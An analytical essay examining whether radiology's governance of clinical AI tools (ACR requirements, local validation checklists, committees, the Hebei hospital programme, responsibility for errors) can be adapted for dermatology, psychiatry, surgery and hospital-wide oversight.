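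Even some radiology software fits the ACR's rule badly. *The Promise of AI for Image-Driven Medicine* (Drogt, Milota and colleagues, 2024) lists the AI tools in use or development at a Dutch hospital, where the researchers interviewed ten radiologists, seven pathologists and four computer scientists in 2020 and 2021. One tool determined a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. The radiologist checked only that it had outlined the joints correctly, and the researchers rated the risk as high. In pathology, the hospital used software that counts dividing cells in a tumour, which a pathologist can check by counting them herself. Another pathology tool, still in research, was meant to predict whether an early bowel cancer would spread, a prediction that is hard to check. A pathology department could therefore adopt the rule for the cell counter but would need a different one for the prediction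 tool.

To monitor an AI that looks for something radiologists already report, Brady and colleagues suggest comparing its output with the radiologists' reports. They add that this may not work for measurements people can't easily reproduce, or for risk scores, which need long follow-up. A ward that wants to monitor a sepsis score should therefore start from their advice about risk scores, even though radiology has much less experience with them.

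They also write that with nearly all authorised software, the radiologist typically notices an AI failure before the report is final. The experiments on automation bias give less reason for confidence. In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, for example, readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used it than when they read alone. This assumption is therefore one of the weaker parts of the advice for another specialty to adopt.

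### Testing a tool on local patients

Brady and colleagues offer a five-step checklist for testing an AI tool locally. The hospital measures the tool's accuracy, calculates how many findings the tool could add to those the radiologists reported, collects its most impressive detections, sorts its errors into types, and decides whether to use it.

Suppose radiologists reported a blood clot in the lung on 200 scans. The software flagged 30 other scans, and a second look confirmed a clot in ten of them. The potential improvement is 10/200, or 5 percent. The formula in the checklist's table includes every additional flag in the numerator, which would give 15 percent, but the accompanying text includes only the correct ones. A hospital that used the table alone could overestimate the benefit threefold.

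The difference matters even more in dermatology. The formula is the same there and in psychiatry, but flagged cases are harder to recheck than in radiology. A radiologist can reopen the 30 scans in an afternoon. If an app flags 30 moles that a dermatologist had judged harmless, she may have to call the patients back and biopsy some of the moles to find out how many the app got right. A psychiatrist whose software flags 30 patients for depression would have to interview them again, and some may have recovered or become ill in the meantime.

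The checklist also gives more weight to false alarms than to missed disease. Brady and colleagues say the decision ultimately depends on how many of the flags are right and how many impressive cases the tool finds. They recommend sorting the missed cases only "when possible". This is a reasonable way to predict whether radiologists will accept a tool, but a hospital that wants to know how well its doctors supervise the tool also needs to know how many of the cases the tool misses are caught by those doctors.

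One piece of their advice applies to other specialties almost unchanged. They suggest running a tool for collapsed lungs only on X-rays of hospital inpatients, because the condition is more common among them and more of the flags will be right. A dermatology clinic could similarly use its app first on patients whom a doctor has already referred for a suspicious mole, but it would have to accept that the app does nothing for everyone else.

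Oversight also depends on staff. In the parameter, medical physicists help make sure that images meet the software's specifications, though the ACR says only that they "may need to be involved". *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) identifies physicists as useful members of AI groups because quality assurance is already part of their job. AHRA, an association for imaging managers, points out that hospitals already know the ACR's accreditation programmes for CT, MRI and mammography. A psychiatric clinic has neither the physicists nor this familiarity with ACR accreditation, so the same requirements would mean much more new work there.

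### How radiology departments govern AI in practice

For *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025) interviewed 22 people between March 2024 and March 2025 about the governance of AI in radiology. Half were in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. They were eight radiologists, eight medical physicists and related specialists, three researchers, two people from industry and a former regulator.

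Practice varied widely across the 15 institutions. One American physicist, whose own hospital was still developing a policy, said some hospitals may have no AI governance at all. An American radiologist said tools arrive one at a time until a department finds that it has five and isn't really tracking the quality of any. In England, the government paid for stroke software across the NHS in 2020 and later set up a fund for other AI tools, but hospitals still adopted and supervised the tools differently, depending on their staff and resources. One radiologist interviewed by Chow and colleagues said many NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, still have no AI committee and don't know who should be on one.

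Interviewees also disagreed about who should monitor a tool in use. Some thought each department should do it, and others preferred a central body such as the NHS or an independent organisation. One American radiologist's department lacked the resources to monitor tools itself and trusted vendors to report how their own products performed. A British participant said so much work goes into approving a tool that monitoring becomes an afterthought, whereas a new member of staff would face audits and appraisals.

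Much of the work falls to volunteers, sometimes medical students or trainee doctors who soon move on. If a hospital has 80 AI tools and re-evaluating each takes two working days a year, the total is 160 days, most of one person's working year. Volunteers might be enough for a radiology department with five tools, but not for a hospital-wide programme.

Committees also differ in their power. Some can block a tool, but a member of one American committee said the group mostly asks for better documentation, since people might find ways around a committee that refuses too forcefully. In the UK, procurement rules can prevent hospitals from testing a product on their own patients before they buy it, so they have to score the evidence the vendor provides. One British participant also described a radiologist who thought a European safety mark meant the software would work on the hospital's patients.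 Either problem would hinder a dermatology department as much as a radiology department.

Twenty-two interviews are too few to show how common each problem is. All but one of the American participants worked at academic medical centres, which tend to adopt technology early. The researchers had no access to staff at poorer hospitals and chose people with experience of AI governance where they could. Typical hospitals may well be less organised than those in the study. Another specialty that wants to copy radiology's governance therefore has to choose between what the societies recommend and what radiology departments do.

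### From imaging committees to hospital committees

One committee described in the interviews started with "AI in radiology" and now covers "AI in imaging", because all its tools analyse images. An American radiologist involved expected it to eventually become a committee for AI in medicine.

The University of Washington's radiology department also wrote a policy, in autumn 2024, for AI that analyses medical images anywhere in the university's health system (Vergara, Kanal and colleagues, 2025, *AI governance*). The policy extends radiology's rules to other departments' images, but not to tools that don't analyse images, such as a sepsis score.

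Jefferson Einstein, an American hospital group, has gone further. Avi Sharma, its director of AI innovation, described the change in a talk reported by Aidoc, a company that sells imaging AI. The group began with a local imaging AI committee, which developed into a structure for the whole organisation as the network grew to more than a dozen hospitals. Generative AI then led to a broader steering committee that covers every specialty. Sharma considers the inventory harder than setting the rules, because the group has to find every commercial and home-made tool and decide which to expand or retire. His account shows that a radiology committee can grow into a general one, but it comes from a vendor's page and includes no figures on errors before or after the change.

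Hospitals have faced a similar problem with medical images. In late 2016, most lacked a common approach to images from radiology, cardiology, ophthalmology and endoscopy, according to Christopher Roth, a member of Duke University's radiology department, in *HIMSS-SIIM Enterprise Imaging Community White Papers*. He writes that a hospital can organise a shared approach by bringing decision-makers from all these specialties into a single body, or by setting common rules and letting each specialty apply them locally.

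Hospitals face the same choice with AI. A single committee can stop two departments from buying the same product and can spot problems that affect every department, but its members may know little about the work they are judging. For example, radiologists on the committee might ask a ward for the sensitivity of its deterioration alerts, as they would for a nodule detector. That figure falls when staff act on the alerts and prevent deterioration, so the committee might withdraw an effective tool. If departments made their own decisions under common rules, the ward could explain why it needs a different measure.

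Some hospitals combine oversight within radiology with input from outside it. ReachMD's *Implementing Effective AI Governance in Radiology* (2026), an unsigned summary, describes how Penn Medicine's radiology department reviews its own AI tools and passes contract and risk questions to the wider organisation through a single contact. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* describes a large British teaching hospital that kept its AI board focused on radiology but gave seats to doctors from emergency and acute medicine. These doctors act on many of the scans, so they can tell the board what happens when an AI result reaches them.

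Other hospitals set up general AI governance without starting from radiology. The James A. Haley Veterans' Hospital in Tampa approved a charter for a hospital-wide AI committee in July 2021, according to The Hospitalist. Yale New Haven Health decided to extend its existing oversight of digital tools to cover AI. One of its leaders told HealthLeaders that about 15 percent of these tools openly used AI and that the share could reach 60 percent within a year. If he is right, a separate AI committee would soon duplicate most of the existing oversight. A hospital that already supervises its software well may do better to build on that oversight than to start from radiology.

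### The hospital in Hebei

The most detailed account of governance outside radiology comes from the First Hospital of Hebei Medical University in China. In *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed the hospital's AI programme from July 2024 to January 2026 to explain why so many medical AI projects end after a short trial.

The programme had three parts. The first was a chatbot that asked outpatients about their symptoms and sent a summary to the doctor. The second suggested cancer treatments to meetings of specialists, who discussed the suggestions along with scans and pathology reports and made the final decisions. The third predicted patients' blood concentration of duloxetine, an antidepressant, to help doctors choose the dose.

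None of the three grew out of a radiology programme, so the case can't show whether radiology's governance works in other specialties, but it does show problems a hospital can meet when it uses AI there. Laboratory records came in inconsistent formats, and staff had to reconcile some by hand before the duloxetine software could use them. The hospital also suspended the cancer system because doctors were unsure what role its recommendations should play. It resumed using the system after administrators defined the recommendations as advice and specified who was responsible. Elsewhere, the paper attributes a suspension, possibly the same one, to uncertainty about who could approve updates to the model.

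From such problems, Tian and colleagues derived six things that a hospital needs if it wants to keep using AI:

1. A permanent unit that owns the AI, with a formal mandate.
2. Data and computing that don't depend on a temporary project.
3. Authorisation that defines what the AI may be used for.
4. Agreed roles for clinicians, engineers and administrators.
5. A way to extend a successful tool to other departments.
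6. Monitoring and control of updates.

The researchers based the list on 17 sets of documents and visual materials, including meeting papers, regulatory filings and usage records. Some of them worked at the hospital and had helped document the programme as it developed. They compared different kinds of record to reduce bias, but they didn't compare the programme with a similar one that had failed at another hospital. They therefore can't show that a programme needs all six to survive, or that having all six is enough.

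Patients completed more than 24,000 conversations with the chatbot in five outpatient departments, most recently about 110 a day. These numbers show that the hospital kept using the system, but not whether the summaries were correct, whether doctors read them, or whether patients were better off. Tian and colleagues say they didn't intend the figures as measures of effectiveness. Patients had little part in the programme's governance, so nobody was systematically asking them about errors that doctors might not see.

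### The same function in a different form

Tian and colleagues use the Hebei case to propose functional transferability, the idea that a governance function can carry over between settings even if a different body performs it. In Hebei, a medical AI laboratory created by administrative order owns the software, but a steering committee could do the same job in a less centralised health system. The Hebei hospital runs its own powerful computers, while a smaller hospital could rent computing from a cloud company under an agreement about patient data.

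Evidence that another hospital has a function would include records such as a written mandate, an authorisation record or a log of software updates. Looking for this evidence avoids the common mistake of copying a committee's name and membership without giving it the power to change anything. It also allows a small dermatology clinic to meet the requirements without a radiology department's bureaucracy, since one doctor with written authority to pause the app might be enough.

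But a log can show that someone performs a function without showing that the function works. For example, a radiology department's monthly report on its AI might compare the AI's findings with biopsies, while a psychiatric clinic's might count how often therapists agreed with the AI after seeing its answer. Both reports would show that monitoring took place, but only the radiology report would provide much information about the AI's errors.

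Some functions may have no equivalent outside radiology. A nurse can make sure that a sepsis score includes a recent blood count, much as a technologist repeats a blurred scan. But a radiologist's second look at a nodule has no counterpart on the ward when the AI predicts a deterioration that hasn't happened. The hospital would have to reduce errors in another way, such as by setting better thresholds. A hospital can use functional transferability to list the jobs it needs done, and support factors to judge whether those jobs will have any effect.

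Tian and colleagues also argue that governance develops as a hospital deals with problems, and that a complete system can't exist in advance. But they still want authorised uses and accountability settled before patients encounter the AI. Their view is therefore closer than it first seems to the ACR's parameter, under which a governance group should oversee tools from selection onwards. The hospital in Hebei filed the cancer system with the national regulator before using it more widely, but doctors' doubts about its role in their meetings emerged only later.

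In *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, staff at an American health system similarly write that they probably couldn't have justified their present committee before they had several tools that needed oversight. A clinic with one AI tool could reasonably start with a named owner for the tool, a limit on its use and a way to stop it, then create a committee when it has enough tools to need one.

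### Who is responsible for an error

Most of the people Ganesh and colleagues interviewed thought the clinician bears final responsibility for what happens to the patient. They usually meant whoever signed the report or acted on the AI's output. The ACR takes a similar position but holds the practice responsible and liable along with the doctor.

These frameworks are easier to apply in radiology than on a ward. One person signs a radiology report, usually with the images in front of her. A sepsis alert might go to a nurse at two in the morning, who calls a junior doctor, who decides to wait because a senior doctor saw the patient at midnight. If the patient gets worse, all three played a part in how the alert was handled, and none of them could have checked the score itself. The hospital would have to decide beforehand who answers an alert and how quickly.

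Ganesh and colleagues worry that clinicians could become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they had little power to control, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. That risk grows when clinicians can't verify the AI's output. A radiologist who accepts a false nodule could have looked more closely, but it would be unfair to hold a nurse to the same standard for accepting a wrong risk score.

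AI results can also reach doctors who never asked for them. A British radiologist described a case in which software reported bleeding in a patient's brain, but a radiologist found none. The treating doctor saw the AI's result and insisted that the radiologist call a specialist at another hospital in the middle of the night to confirm. The doctor's caution was understandable, but a doctor who doesn't know how often the software is wrong can't tell how much weight to give its results.

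Brady and colleagues warn about this too, because many hospitals send AI results straight to the archive, where other doctors can see them. The ACR recommends against communicating or permanently storing the results until a qualified user has included them in the ordinary report. Following this advice would have prevented the argument over the brain scan. It would be a bad rule for sepsis alerts, which have to reach the ward quickly. It already fits poorly with stroke software that alerts the treatment team before a radiologist has read the scan. Doctors who receive these alerts need the training that radiologists get, including on how often the software raises a false alarm.

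The people who receive the results should also have a say before the software arrives. Another British radiologist thought doctors had become prejudiced against a stroke tool, which some of them switched off, because nobody had consulted them before introducing it.

Surgeons have started to address the same questions. *From scanner to scalpel* adapts IDEAL, a framework first developed for judging new surgical techniques, for AI in both radiology and brain surgery. It recommends assigning responsibilities throughout a tool's life, because clinicians, hospitals and developers may all have contributed to an error. Here radiology is borrowing from surgery, which makes sense because surgeons have long had to evaluate procedures whose results depend on the operator's skill.

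### Advice written for every specialty

Hospitals can also find the general oversight functions in guidance that isn't specific to radiology. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's (IHI's) *AI Governance* recommends a group with clinical, technical, legal and ethical expertise that validates each tool before use, sets explicit thresholds for going ahead, and monitors the tool afterwards. These recommendations overlap heavily with the ACR's requirements, although the IHI wrote them for whole health systems.

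The general advice focuses more on authority. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, tells health systems to establish accountability first, beginning with their senior executives. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy adds that AI committees need direct access to leaders who take their recommendations seriously, because a single department's manager may make the final decision to buy a tool. A radiology committee that takes on the whole hospital would need this authority, since a surgeon or a psychiatrist has no reason to obey the head of radiology.

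Radiology's documents are more useful for practical details, such as which facts to record about each tool and why its champion shouldn't vote on it. They contain little about how to judge a tool that guides an operation. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from SAGES, an American surgical society, suggests that a hospital committee review the tools and audit them regularly, with specialty societies advising it on the training and qualifications each tool requires. A hospital could combine an inventory based on radiology's with surgeons' standards for using AI in the operating theatre.

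None of these works compares a framework borrowed from radiology with one that another specialty designed for itself. Tian and colleagues write that few studies examine both governance and clinical outcomes. Hospitals can therefore find plenty of advice on what a committee should do but little evidence about which committees prevent errors.

Researchers could compare the frameworks directly in 40 dermatology clinics that are about to introduce the same app, randomly assigning half to radiology's requirements and half to a framework written by dermatologists. Each clinic would photograph a sample of unflagged moles again a year later. The researchers would then count the melanomas that both the app and the clinic had missed, the unnecessary biopsies, and the hours staff spent on governance. If the clinical results were similar, the framework that took less staff time would be the better choice.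 If clinics using radiology's requirements missed more melanomas, their records might show which requirement had failed. Melanomas are uncommon, so the clinics would have to examine many moles. The researchers might get an answer sooner by inserting photographs of known melanomas that the app had failed to flag.
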